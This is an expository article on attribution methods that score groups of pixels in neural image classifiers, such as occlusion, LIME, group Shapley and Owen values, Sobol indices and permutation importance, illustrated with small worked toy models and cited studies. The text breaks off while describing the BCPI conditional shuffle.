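# Importance scores for groups of pixels in neural image classifiers, compared with gradient and perturbation attributions

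## Pixels, groups of pixels and what an importance score claims

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "saxophone". An attribution method is a second program that then assigns numbers to parts of the picture to show which parts the classifier's output depended on. Many attribution methods give a number to every pixel. Others give one number to a group of pixels, such as a square patch or the outline of a dog, and a few of these define that number to lie between 0 and 1. Pixel scores and group scores for the same picture can differ greatly, in large part because they measure different things.

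*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained classifier as a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns one real number, the evidence for a given class. That number is usually the logit, the class's score before a final step (the softmax) turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

An importance map can change depending on whether it explains a class's logit or its probability. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses an elephant picture whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, since these classes share most of their features. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and showed that the ears separated the winning class from its rivals. A probability can fall because the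 evidence for its class has shrunk or because another class has gained. A logit does not have that ambiguity, and from here on f stands for a logit.

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input, that divides the credit for an output among the features. A positive number means that the feature raised the class score, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. A feature can be a single pixel, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) extends the word to any grouping or description of the input, from image patches to attributes like "furry". Credit is always relative to something, and most methods compare the picture with a baseline, meaning the values that stand in for missing pixels (black, a blur, or the average of the data set). Many methods divide the difference between f on the picture and f on the baseline among the features. A method satisfies completeness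 if its scores add up to exactly that difference.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the choice of method can change the explanation considerably.

A gradient score is based on how fast the logit changes in response to a tiny change in a pixel. A perturbation score is based on how much the logit changes when the pixel is removed or replaced with another value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes gradients as infinitesimal perturbations. Under that description, the two scores differ mainly in the size of the change to the pixel.

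### Why single pixels are awkward units

Samek and colleagues note that VGG-16, a widely used network, takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Some attribution methods require, in principle, the classifier's response to every subset of the features. With 16 patches there are 65,536 subsets, but with 50,176 pixels the number of subsets has about 15,000 digits.

Neighbouring pixels also carry nearly the same information. The colour of one pixel in the middle of a blue sky can be guessed from the pixels around it, so blanking it out removes almost no information. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) describes the extreme case of an ideal classifier, whose score would stay the same if one pixel of an object were deleted, whatever else was missing from the picture. Each pixel of the object would then get an importance score of zero, even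 though the object as a whole would get all the credit.

In a real classifier, removing a single pixel can have a measurable effect. Zintgraf and colleagues found this on AlexNet, an early deep network, though they had expected no effect. But when they removed one pixel at a time, they could make little sense of which spots counted for the class and which against. Removing windows of 10 by 10 pixels gave clearer maps, and very large windows gave blurred ones. They also noted that the maps for large windows were not simple averages of the maps for small ones, so removing a patch reveals something that removing its pixels one at a time does not.

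Gradients have a related problem. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. So a pixel score can accurately measure the network's local sensitivity but still be a poor guide to which parts of the picture mattered.

Some pixels matter only in combination with others. One edge of a letter, for example, may be evidence only when the other edge is also present. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, built a method that looks for sets of pixels that jointly produce high confidence. It measures the pixels' cooperative influence as well as their individual effects.

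### A model with four pixels

A very small model shows both problems, the redundant pixels and the cooperating ones, with numbers that anyone can check by hand:

f = 2·x1·x2 + max(x3, x4)

The picture is x = (1, 1, 1, 0.9) and the baseline is zero for every pixel. Pixels 1 and 2 form group A, and pixels 3 and 4 form group B. The first term is a product, so it is zero if either pixel of A is set to zero. The second term is the larger of two nearly equal values, so setting only one pixel of B to zero barely changes it. On this picture f = 2 + 1 = 3, and on the baseline f = 0.

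| Set to zero | f afterwards | Drop in f |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixel 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Group A | 1 | 2 |
| Group B | 2 | 1 |

The four single-pixel drops add up to 4.1, although the output can fall by only 3. Pixels 1 and 2 contribute through their product, so removing either one removes their whole joint effect of 2, and the sum counts that effect twice. Pixels 3 and 4 can each nearly replace the other, so removing only one barely changes the output. Adding the pixel drops by region makes A seem forty times as important as B (4 against 0.1), but removing whole regions gives a ratio of two to one.

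The group drops here add up to exactly 3 because the groups match the terms of the formula. If pixels 1 and 3 were in one group and pixels 2 and 4 in the other, the drops would be 2.1 and 2, which again add up to 4.1. Putting all four pixels in one group gives a drop of 3, which is correct but doesn't show where the evidence lies. Using groups therefore helps only if the groups are reasonably good.

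There is also more than one way to score a group. The group scores in the table come from removing all of a group's pixels together. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) instead sums the Shapley values of the group's members. Shapley values are a kind of attribution from game theory that satisfies completeness, and the group scores satisfy it too if the groups do not overlap and together include every feature. If some features are left out, the method puts them in a residual group and rescales. The quality of a sum depends on the scores that go into it, and summing the single-pixel drops in the table gives the misleading 4 and 0.1.

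### How to form the groups

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes the usual set-up, which splits the d features into g non-overlapping groups that together cover the image and queries the classifier only with whole groups present or absent. The explanation then has g scores instead of d, and these depend on where the group boundaries are drawn.

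The simplest choice is a grid of square patches. A grid is easy to reproduce and suits vision transformers, which also cut their input into square patches, but a grid line can run through a face. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) uses blocks of 4 by 4 pixels for the small CIFAR images and 32 by 32 for ImageNet photographs. It calls these blocks superpixels, a word that most authors keep for irregular segments. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that coarse grids favour diffuse cues, while fine grids can pick out localised ones but risk more noise.

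Superpixels in the stricter sense are connected segments of similar pixels that an algorithm finds. The most common algorithm is SLIC, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as k-means clustering in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. SLIC spreads k centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, then moves each centre to the mean of its pixels and repeats. This produces a few hundred compact segments that tend to follow the edges of objects. *Less is More* (2025) also recommends Segment Anything, a large segmentation model whose regions come closer to whole objects. These regions can overlap, so they need trimming to form a partition.

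Experts can also draw the regions. For brain scans, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* uses an anatomical atlas, which makes the groups easy for a doctor to interpret. But each scan must first be aligned with the atlas, and fixing the regions in advance may bias the findings. Such groups are hard to produce automatically. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to measure how well groups of features match expert knowledge, and found that the groups from popular explanation methods matched that knowledge poorly.

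Groups can also be formed by clustering features whose values rise and fall together across examples. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, list this as one way to define blocks of features, alongside domain knowledge and patches. For raw pixels, clustering makes most sense when the images are aligned, as scans and centred digits are. In holiday photographs, the pixel at row 40, column 60 can show something different in each image. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) train an attention module to pick new groups for each image, each containing a fifth of the features. The groups may overlap, and they become part of a new model that predicts from them, so the scores explain that model.

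The choice of superpixel algorithm made little difference in one ablation. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) presents a method that selects superpixels and classifies the image from those alone. Replacing SLIC with another algorithm, Watershed, changed the method's accuracy from 94.42% to 93.95% on ImageNet-9 and from 89.53% to 90.05% on COCO-10. But the ablation kept the number of segments roughly constant and used only ordinary photographs.

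Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, got a very different result on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They used LIME, which masks random sets of segments, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the segment scores. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and measured how well the segment rankings agreed between runs. The rank correlation was 0.43 with the superpixel algorithm Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, 0.93 with boxes around the printed text and 0.98 with a plain 4 by 4 grid.

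Some of that gap probably comes from the number of segments. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell from 0.84 (4 by 4) to 0.62 (30 by 10). The two studies suggest that the choice of superpixel algorithm matters less than the number of segments and how well they suit the type of image.

### One picture or a whole data set

All the scores in the four-pixel example are image-level scores, which concern the output on one picture. A data-set-level score is a single number computed from many pictures and shared by all of them. The literature often calls image-level scores local and data-set-level scores global, but "global" has other uses. Samek and colleagues, for instance, apply it to the search for an input that maximizes a network's output.

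The two levels measure different things. On a second picture, x = (1, 0, 1, 0.9), the toy model's product is zero, f = 1, and removing group A changes nothing. A's image-level score is therefore 2 on the first picture and 0 on the second. The average, 1, is a fair summary of the pair but differs from A's score on either picture.

Data-set-level methods also differ from image-level ones in what they explain. Several of those that Covert and colleagues catalogue measure how much the model's error over the data set grows when a feature is missing, whereas an image-level score usually concerns the output itself, whether or not it is correct. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) defines the correlation impact ratio as a number between 0 and 1. This ratio is a data-set-level score because it depends on how a feature varies with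 the output across examples.

The level restricts the choice of groups. A grid patch covers the same position in every image, so it can have one score shared across images. SLIC computes new segments for each image, so segment 17 in one image does not correspond to segment 17 in another.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the output depends on. In the toy model, anyone can check this against the formula. A trained network has no formula short enough to read, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

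A score can be faithful to the classifier without looking sensible to a person. Telnoff and colleagues used RVL-CDIP, a document collection with a known flaw: identification codes printed on the pages reveal the class. Scores based on text boxes showed that the classifier relied on these codes, which scores based on superpixels often obscured. An archivist would call the codes irrelevant to what makes a page an invoice, but their high scores were correct because they described what the classifier used.

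Stability is how little the scores change when something else changes slightly. Lin and colleagues study whether a small change in the picture or the model can produce only a correspondingly small change in the scores. For data-set-level scores, stability also concerns the choice of pictures, since another sample will give somewhat different scores.

The toy model shows why grouping can help. If x4 rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the drop for pixel 3 goes from 0.1 to 0 and the drop for pixel 4 goes from 0 to 0.1, so the two pixels swap ranks. The drop for group B only goes from 1 to 1.1.

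Stability does not guarantee faithfulness. A method that gave every group 0.5 on every picture would be perfectly stable but useless. In the document study, the 4 by 4 grid gave the most repeatable rankings, but it did worse than the text boxes when Telnoff and colleagues masked regions in order of importance and measured the remaining class score. The grid averaged 0.126 and the text boxes 0.031, where lower is better. SLIC also did better than the grid, at 0.089, but the scores varied widely across pages, and the grid beat SLIC when they added regions back instead of masking them.

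Dividing the toy model's group drops by their total puts the scores between 0 and 1, turning 2 and 1 into about 0.67 and 0.33. The ranking stays the same, including any mistakes in it, but the reader can no longer tell whether the drops added up to 3 units of logit or 30.

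## Removing a region from one image

The most direct way to score a region is to hide it, run the classifier again and record how far the class score falls. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Sobol indices all start from that step, but they differ in which regions they hide together and how they turn the outputs into scores. All of them can be computed without the network's weights or gradients, so their running time depends mainly on the number of forward passes (runs of the classifier on one picture). In the formulas, v(S) is the logit when only the groups in the set S are visible and baseline values fill the rest of the picture.

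### One patch at a time

Patch occlusion runs the classifier once on the intact picture and once more for each patch, with baseline values covering that patch. The score of patch i is the drop:

R(i) = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced)

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives the number of forward passes as 1 + (L/w)² for an image L pixels wide and patches w pixels wide. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches takes 197 passes. An 8,192-pixel image with 8-pixel patches takes 1,048,577.

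Occlusion gives misleading scores to regions that can replace each other or depend on each other, as the single-pixel drops did in the four-pixel model. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where covering just one eye or just the mouth may barely lower the score, but covering both may lower it a lot. Scores can also be too high. Suppose f = x1·x2·x3, with all three pixels equal to 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Hiding any one pixel takes the output from 1 to 0, so each pixel scores 1 and the scores add up to 3, even though hiding all three lowers the output by only 1.

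### LIME: a linear fit to random masks

LIME, the method from the document study, hides random sets of regions instead. For a picture with g superpixels it draws n lists of zeros and ones, where zj = 1 keeps superpixel j and zj = 0 replaces it. It then chooses weights by least squares so that

v(z) ≈ w0 + w1·z1 + … + wg·zg

The weight wj is the score of superpixel j. Samek and colleagues describe the fit as matching the classifier over a chosen distribution of inputs around the picture, so the weights also depend on that distribution. LIME takes n forward passes, and the user picks n. More segments need more masks. When Rashid, Amparore and colleagues compared LIME with other methods in *ShapBPT* (2026), they allowed five passes per segment.

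In the four-pixel model, an equally weighted fit to all 16 on/off combinations gives the pixels weights of 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.45. These add up to 3, the right total, and the two interchangeable pixels now get credit because some masks hide both of them. The total can be wrong when a weighted sum of single regions cannot reproduce the model, as with the product f = x1·x2·x3. Its average output is 1/4 when a given pixel is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so each pixel gets a weight of 1/4 and the weights add up to 3/4 rather than 1.

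### Groups as players in a Shapley value

The Shapley value keeps the total right by construction. Reveal the groups one by one in a random order, and credit each group with the change in output at the moment it appears. A group's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, write this as

φ(G) = Σ |T|!·(g − |T| − 1)!/g! · [v(T and G) − v(T)]

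where T runs over every set of groups that excludes G, and |T| is the number of groups in T. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^g sets of groups, which is 32 forward passes for five groups. Jullum and colleagues calculate that putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the sum by a factor of more than 10^13.

*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces the group Shapley value to work by Gul in 1989 and proves that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, a group that never changes the output must get zero, groups with the same effect must get the same score, and a group's score in the sum of two models must equal the sum of its scores in each.

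A group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. Suppose f = x1·x2·x3, where each x is 1 if its pixel is present and 0 if it is removed. The output rises from 0 to 1 when the last pixel is added. Each pixel comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and the values of pixels 1 and 2 sum to 2/3. If pixels 1 and 2 are instead treated as one player, that player and pixel 3 each come last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

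The gap can be much larger. If an output needs ten pixels at once and nine of them lie in one region, that region's pixel values sum to 0.9, but the region gets only 0.5 when it is treated as one of two players. Summing favours the region with more of the necessary pixels. The group value, however, depends on how the rest of the picture is divided. Pixel 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the other two pixels are merged into one player.

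Jullum and colleagues prove that summing the Shapley values of a group's features gives the group's own Shapley value if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group and the groups are statistically independent. Independence is needed because they fill in missing features by averaging over likely values. With a fixed baseline, the first condition is enough. The four-pixel model meets that condition. Its pixel Shapley values are 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.45, so group A gets 2 and group B gets 1 by either calculation. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely meet both conditions. They see no reason to prefer the summed version, which takes more computation and is not a proper Shapley value for the groups.

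They also simulated ten features in three or five groups. The difference between the two versions grew with the correlation between features in different groups. Adding simple products of features from different groups had no effect, but more complicated two-feature terms produced a large gap even when the features were independent. That gap is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because when features are independent, a term that uses one feature from each of two groups gives both groups the same credit under either version. It more likely comes from error in the estimates, which used 1,000 random draws each.

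In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of passes without grouping pixels. They keep single pixels as the players but vary only those within k steps of the pixel they are scoring. By their count, this takes 2^(4k²) passes per pixel on a pixel grid, or 16 for k = 1 and 65,536 for k = 2. A second version needs fewer passes because it uses only connected sets of pixels. They prove that the error is small if distant pixels add almost no information about a pixel once its neighbours are known. The scores still belong to single pixels, so even with k = 1, the first version needs about 800,000 passes for an image of 50,176 pixels.

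### Groups inside groups: the Owen value

The Owen value extends the Shapley value to nested groups, such as a picture that splits into halves, then quarters, and so on down to pixels. For a tree in which every region T splits into two parts, T1 and T2, Rashid and colleagues give a recursive formula for the score of a pixel in T1:

Ω(Q, T) = ½·Ω(Q and T2, T1) + ½·Ω(Q, T1)

Q is the set of regions that are already visible. The formula averages two cases, one with the neighbouring part T2 visible and one with it hidden. For a region that does not split further, the formula divides the change in output from revealing that region equally among its pixels.

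For f = x1·x2·x3 with {1,2} and {3} at the top of the tree, pixels 1 and 2 get 1/4 each and pixel 3 gets 1/2. These pixel scores add up to the group scores, unlike the ordinary pixel Shapley values.

A full tree of depth d takes on the order of 4^d forward passes, because each extra level doubles both the number of regions and the number of settings in which to test them. Practical versions therefore fix the number of passes and repeatedly split the region with the highest total score, using two passes per split.

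### Sobol indices: shares of variance

Occlusion, Shapley values and equally weighted LIME all score a group with a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on masked images, as Lin and colleagues show for a wider family of methods. Sobol indices instead measure the share of the output's variation under random masking that comes from each group, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Fel and colleagues took them from sensitivity analysis, where physicists and economists use them to find the inputs that most affect a model's output.

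Let M(i) be the random mask on group i. The first-order index is

S(i) = Var(E[f | M(i)]) / Var(f)

Here E[f | M(i)] is the average output for a given setting of group i, with the masks on all other groups left random. The total index also counts every interaction that involves the group:

ST(i) = E[Var(f | all masks except M(i))] / Var(f)

It follows that 0 ≤ S(i) ≤ ST(i) ≤ 1.

Suppose that each group in the four-pixel model stays visible with probability one half. Switching A on or off changes the output by 2, which adds 2²/4 = 1 to the variance. Switching B changes it by 1, which adds 1²/4 = 0.25. The total variance is 1.25, so A has a Sobol index of 0.8 and B has 0.2. Removing A has twice the effect of removing B, but A's index is four times as large because variance depends on the square of the effect. An index of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a region supplies 80% of the logit. The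 index also has no sign, so a region that lowered the class score by 2 would get 0.8 too.

Applied to f = x1·x2·x3 with the groups {1,2} and {3}, the methods give quite different numbers:

| Method | {1,2} | {3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of whole groups | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel Shapley values, summed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value with groups as players | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME on groups, all masks weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
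| First-order Sobol index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total Sobol index | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

A third of the variance comes from the interaction between the groups. The first-order indices leave this share out, and adding the total indices together counts it twice.

For photographs, Fel and colleagues divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid of regions and use masks that dim each region by varying amounts towards the baseline. They draw two sets of N masks. For each region, they build a third set, identical to the first except that the region's own values come from the second. The region's total index is half the mean squared difference between the outputs on the first and third sets, divided by the overall variance of the outputs. With d regions, this takes N·(d + 2) forward passes, which is 3,936 for N = 32 and d = 121. The bounds apply only to the exact index, so an estimate from so few masks can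 exceed 1.

These estimates settled fairly quickly. Fel and colleagues took a map from 10,000 passes as the reference and measured how well maps made with fewer passes reproduced its ranking. After 1,000 passes the rank correlation was 0.8, compared with 0.65 for RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the class scores they produce. Because the indices have no sign, they also tried multiplying each one by the sign of the region's occlusion score. They recommend this for pictures that contain several kinds of object, where covering the wrong object can cause most of the variance. On the VOC photographs, adding the signs made the top-scored pixel fall on the right object more often for one network (89.8% with signs, 87.7% without) but less often for another (86.7% with signs, 89.6% without).

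The index also depends on how much the masks hide. If each group in the product example stayed visible nine times out of ten, the first-order index would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 and the total index would fall from 0.67 to 0.53. Fel and colleagues saw this effect with film reviews. Their masks removed half the words on average, and plain occlusion identified the decisive words better than the index did. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the difference disappeared.

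### What to put in place of the region

The baseline can change all of these scores. In the four-pixel model, raising the baseline from 0 to 0.5 changes the drops for A and B from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, and their Sobol indices from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. With a baseline of 1, both groups score zero because replacing either one leaves the output at 3. Similarly, a black baseline leaves black pixels unchanged, so a black cat cannot score highly for its color.

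Lin and colleagues distinguish three ways to remove features. The simplest replaces them with fixed values. The second averages the output over values drawn from other images in the data set, regardless of what remains visible. The third averages over values that are plausible given the visible part, so it would fill a hole in a blue sky with more sky. Some researchers consider the third the most informative, but it requires a model of what images look like, and errors in that model affect the scores.

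Fixed values also require the least computation, since each mask takes one forward pass instead of the M passes needed to average over M replacements. Chen and colleagues chose fixed values for this reason and used the average pixel intensity of the image. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) prefers a fixed baseline because the resulting Shapley values preserve more of the desired axioms.

A plain grey square has sharp edges and a colour that may not belong in the scene, so the classifier may respond to the square as well as to the loss of the region. To address this, Samek and colleagues mention inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill in the removed region. Danese and colleagues use a simpler method. They divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and replace each pixel with the mean of its cell, which removes fine detail but keeps the broad colours.

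They tested how much the fill matters by covering single small patches in 244 photographs and counting the background patches that moved the logit more than the typical object patch did. For ResNet-50, 22.4% of background patches did so with grey, 18.5% with a blur of matched strength and 16.2% with cell means. Grey therefore made the background look more important than the other fills did. But if a classifier relies on the overall blue of the sky, cell means leave most of that evidence in place, so the sky gets a low score despite its importance.

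### Shapley scores on a tree of image regions

LIME cannot correct a poor segmentation because it fixes the segments before running the classifier. The Owen value allows regions to be refined by splitting them in a tree, but the computation grows steeply with the tree's depth, so the tree should isolate the important regions in few cuts. The standard version, SHAP's partition explainer, halves rectangles along their longer side, so it may need many cuts to trace an object's outline.

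Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT builds the tree from the picture's colours instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

where all three quantities describe the merged region. This continues until one region covers the whole picture. The colour term joins similar pixels, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. The classifier plays no part in building the tree, but its outputs then determine which branches ShapBPT splits.

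Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments on photo classifiers, an object detector, facial attributes and hazelnut defects. With 100, 500 and 1,000 passes, ShapBPT did better overall than the rectangular version at matching object outlines and on deletion and insertion curves. Even with 100 passes, it beat most of the other methods.

Matching an object's outline is a weak test by itself, because regions that follow colour edges will fit the object well whether or not the classifier used all of it. One experiment avoids this problem with an artificial model that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels still visible, so the outline is the correct answer by definition. But this model suits a colour-based tree unusually well, because its evidence stops exactly at the object's edge.

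Twenty people also ranked four explanations for each of four photographs by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, ahead of the gradient-based method Grad-CAM (33%), LIME (10%) and the rectangular version (6%). This is evidence of what people like to look at, and they may prefer neat outlines even when the scores inside them are wrong.

Danese and colleagues later tested both trees on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and got a result less favourable to ShapBPT. As they removed the top regions, the class score with ResNet-50 averaged 0.066 for the rectangular tree and 0.125 for ShapBPT, where lower is better. With VGG16, it averaged 0.051 and 0.096. ShapBPT scored higher when they joined four photographs into one and measured how much of the positive score fell in the correct quarter (0.844 against 0.748). They used each method's published settings, so differences in budget may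 explain part of the conflict with the original results.

### Searching an image with billions of pixels

Tissue scans for cancer diagnosis can contain billions of pixels, with the tumour in a tiny fraction of them. A coarse grid dilutes such a small target, and a fine grid needs far too many forward passes. Danese and colleagues' method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), spends its passes where coarse occlusion finds an effect:

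1. Run the classifier on the intact image, then occlude each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. This takes 17 passes.
2. Keep every cell whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a quarter of the largest effect at that level.
3. Split each of these cells into four, occlude the new cells, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cells are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget of 2,048 passes runs out.
4. Apply 127 random masks on a 16 by 16 grid and fit a linear model much like LIME's, to rank the areas that the search did not resolve.

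The fit in step 4 favours solutions with few non-zero terms. The terms can be single patches or Haar wavelets, which are simple patterns that contrast neighbouring blocks.

If the search splits at most k cells at each of ℓ levels, it takes at most 17 + 4kℓ passes. An 8,192-pixel image has eight levels, so following a single cell to the last level takes at most 49 passes, plus the 127 random masks. Occlusion at the same resolution would take over a million passes. The search saves fewer passes when the evidence is less compact. On 8,192-pixel test scenes, increasing the number of targets from one to sixteen raised the number of passes from 201 to 772.

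In scenes with one checkerboard target, WaFR's highest-scored pixel lay inside the target at least 99.5% of the time, at every size up to 8,192 pixels. At 8,192 pixels, with the same number of passes, the rate was 25% for RISE and 3.6% for HiPe, an earlier hierarchical method. At 512 pixels, HiPe's rate was slightly higher than WaFR's.

On real slides of lymph nodes, with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels each, WaFR took a median of 176 passes. The system reuses stored features for the unmasked parts of a slide, which reduces the computation per pass. Danese and colleagues measured how reliably tumour patches outranked nearby healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR scored 0.949 and h-Shap, the closest method that uses only masking, scored 0.922, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two methods differed more in the number of passes, with WaFR taking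 458 on one slide and h-Shap 27,968. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, located the tumours better than WaFR did.

On smaller crops from such slides, WaFR scored 0.684 on the same kind of measure, behind Sobol indices (0.752) and ShapBPT (0.739). It did much better on photographs of industrial defects, where 65% of its positive score in the VisA data set and 90% in Real-IAD fell inside the box around the defect. These shares are high partly because WaFR gives positive scores only to the small regions its search selected. When Danese and colleagues kept the linear model's positive scores outside those regions, the share fell by about five percentage points on VisA and three on Real-IAD, and WaFR still ranked first on both.

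Redundant evidence is a harder problem because the search occludes one region at a time. Suppose the four pixels of the small model were four cells at the same level. Their drops are 2, 2, 0.1 and 0, so the cut-off is 0.5 and the search abandons the last two cells, even though hiding both would lower the logit by 1. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that WaFR can miss redundant or interacting regions in this way. Some of the 127 random masks will hide both cells and recover part of the credit, but only at the resolution of the 16 by 16 grid, where each cell is 512 pixels wide for an image 8,192 pixels wide.

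## Shuffling a region across a data set

Hiding a region in one picture requires a choice of filling. Permutation importance takes the filling from the data set itself. Each image gets the same patch from another image, and the score is the resulting loss of accuracy over all the images. Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001, one feature at a time. The grouped version shuffles all the features of a group together. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, apply it to images as follows:

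1. Run the trained classifier on a set of labelled images and record its performance, such as its accuracy.
2. Pick one patch position and shuffle the contents of that patch among the images, leaving the rest of each image alone.
3. Run the classifier again and record how far its performance falls.
4. Repeat with new random shuffles, average the falls, and move on to the next patch.

All the pixels in a patch follow the same shuffle, so the patch moves in one piece. Shuffling each pixel separately would turn the patch into noise. Cedro and Chlebus use 16 by 16 patches on 224-pixel images, which gives 196 patches per image. Ten shuffles per patch would take 1,961 forward passes per image, about ten times as many as patch occlusion.

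A score of 0.05 means accuracy falls by five percentage points when the patch no longer matches its image. The score depends on the correct labels, so it can be negative for a patch that the classifier relies on but is misled by.

Permutation importance is calculated over a whole data set, so it cannot explain one image. Suppose 2 of 100 scans show a tumour, both in the same patch, and the classifier finds every tumour. Shuffling that patch will usually move the tumours from the two diseased scans into two healthy ones. The classifier then gets four scans wrong, and the patch scores about 0.04 for all 100 scans, although only two of them contain a tumour. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists this averaging over unlike cases as a main reason data-set-level explanations are misleading. Cedro and Chlebus show permutation maps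 beside single chest X-rays. Such a map can describe one X-ray only if it uses the change in the classifier's output for that X-ray, which makes it a form of occlusion with another image's patch as the baseline.

A group can also be an entire image channel. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022) shuffles channels of weather images, such as the infrared channel, using 30 random samples of 250 images. The most important channel was vertically integrated liquid, a radar estimate of the water in a column of air, for a network that detects whether an image contains any lightning, and infrared for a network that predicts the number of flashes.

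*DEPICT* (2024) shuffles concepts instead of pixels. It swaps a concept such as "couch" among the images' captions, generates new images from the altered captions with a diffusion model, and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. It identified the important concepts better than Grad-CAM and LIME at most of the thresholds tested. The method assumes that the classifier performs about as well on generated images as on real ones, and that changing one concept doesn't change the others. If removing the couch also removes the living room, the score for "couch" includes the living room's effect.

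### Two identical patches

Shuffling can put a patch into surroundings where it could never occur. Suppose patches 1 and 2 are both black (0) in half the images and both white (1) in the other half. The correct answer is their shared value, and the model outputs their average, (x1 + x2)/2, so it is always right.

Shuffling patch 1 alone gives half of the images one black patch and one white patch, a combination that never occurs in the data. The model outputs 0.5 for these images, a squared error of 0.25, so the mean squared error over all images rises to 0.125.

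A conditional shuffle swaps patch 1 only among images that have the same patch 2. Those images also have the same patch 1, so nothing changes and the score is zero. Shuffling both patches together keeps them matched to each other but gives half of the images the wrong pair. The model is off by 1 on those images, so the mean error is 0.5.

| Treatment | Mean squared error | Images with mismatched patches |
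|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Shuffle patch 1 alone | 0.125 | Half |
| Shuffle patch 1 among images with the same patch 2 | 0 | None |
| Shuffle both patches together | 0.5 | None |
| Retrain without patch 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Retrain without either patch | 0.25 | Not applicable |

The ordinary score correctly shows that this model uses patch 1, and the conditional score correctly shows that patch 1 adds nothing beyond patch 2. Only shuffling the two patches together shows that the model depends entirely on the pair.

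The 0.125 also depends on what the model outputs for impossible images. A model that outputs the product x1·x2 matches the averaging model on every real image. Shuffling patch 1 raises the product model's error by 0.25, twice as much, because it outputs 0 whenever the patches differ. So ordinary shuffling can give different scores to two models whose outputs are identical on all the real data.

A model retrained without patch 1 can get all the information it needs from patch 2. A model retrained without either patch can do no better than output 0.5 every time, for an error of 0.25. The joint shuffle gives twice that error because it supplies the original model with wrong evidence, whereas retraining lets the model adapt to having none.

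Shuffling a patch as a unit keeps its pixels consistent with each other but not with the pixels around it, so grouping reduces the number of impossible combinations but does not remove them all.

### BCPI: a conditional shuffle with p-values

An exact conditional shuffle needs images that agree on everything outside the group, and among photographs there are practically none. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2024), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, replace exact matching with an approximation. Their method, Block-Based Conditional Permutation Importance (BCPI), trains a random forest to predict the group's values from all the other features. The remainder, meaning the actual values minus the predicted ones, is the part that the other features do not explain, and BCPI shuffles only that part among the examples:

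new values = prediction from the other features + shuffled remainder

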